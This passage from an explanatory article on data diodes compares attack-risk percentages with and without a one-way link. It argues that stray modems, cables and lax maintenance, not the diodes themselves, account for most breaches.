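| Perfect diode | 0% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 23% |
| Perfect diode, more capable attacker | 0% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 42% |
| Ordinary link, more capable attacker | 40% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 65% |
| Perfect diode, other chances halved | 0% | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 12% |

So even with a perfect link, the network's security depends on the attacker's intelligence. The diode still helps against the more capable attacker. With an ordinary link, the total risk from that attacker would have been 65%, because they would also have been better at breaking the link. In this example, the diode removes 15 percentage points of risk against the weaker attacker and 23 against the stronger one.

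The real paths are not independent. One software flaw may let an attacker into both hosts, and a persuaded employee may also be the person who configures the gateway. Attackers also choose where to spend their effort. An attacker with time for only one attempt would pick the ordinary link, which would succeed 20% of the time. With the diode in place, the best remaining choice would succeed only 10% of the time.

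OPSWAT describes stray cables, modems and USB devices as "architectural, preventable issues, not diode failures". This is a fair defence of diodes. Nobody in this section's cases sent data backwards through one, and the owner could have prevented most of these cases with a locked cabinet, a separate management network or an inspection after each repair.

Preventing these other paths takes work every year and after every visit by a technician, and the surveys suggest that many organisations do not keep it up. The link itself stays one-way without such upkeep because its receiving side has no light source to send data back, so staff who would otherwise be patching a firewall can look for forgotten modems instead.
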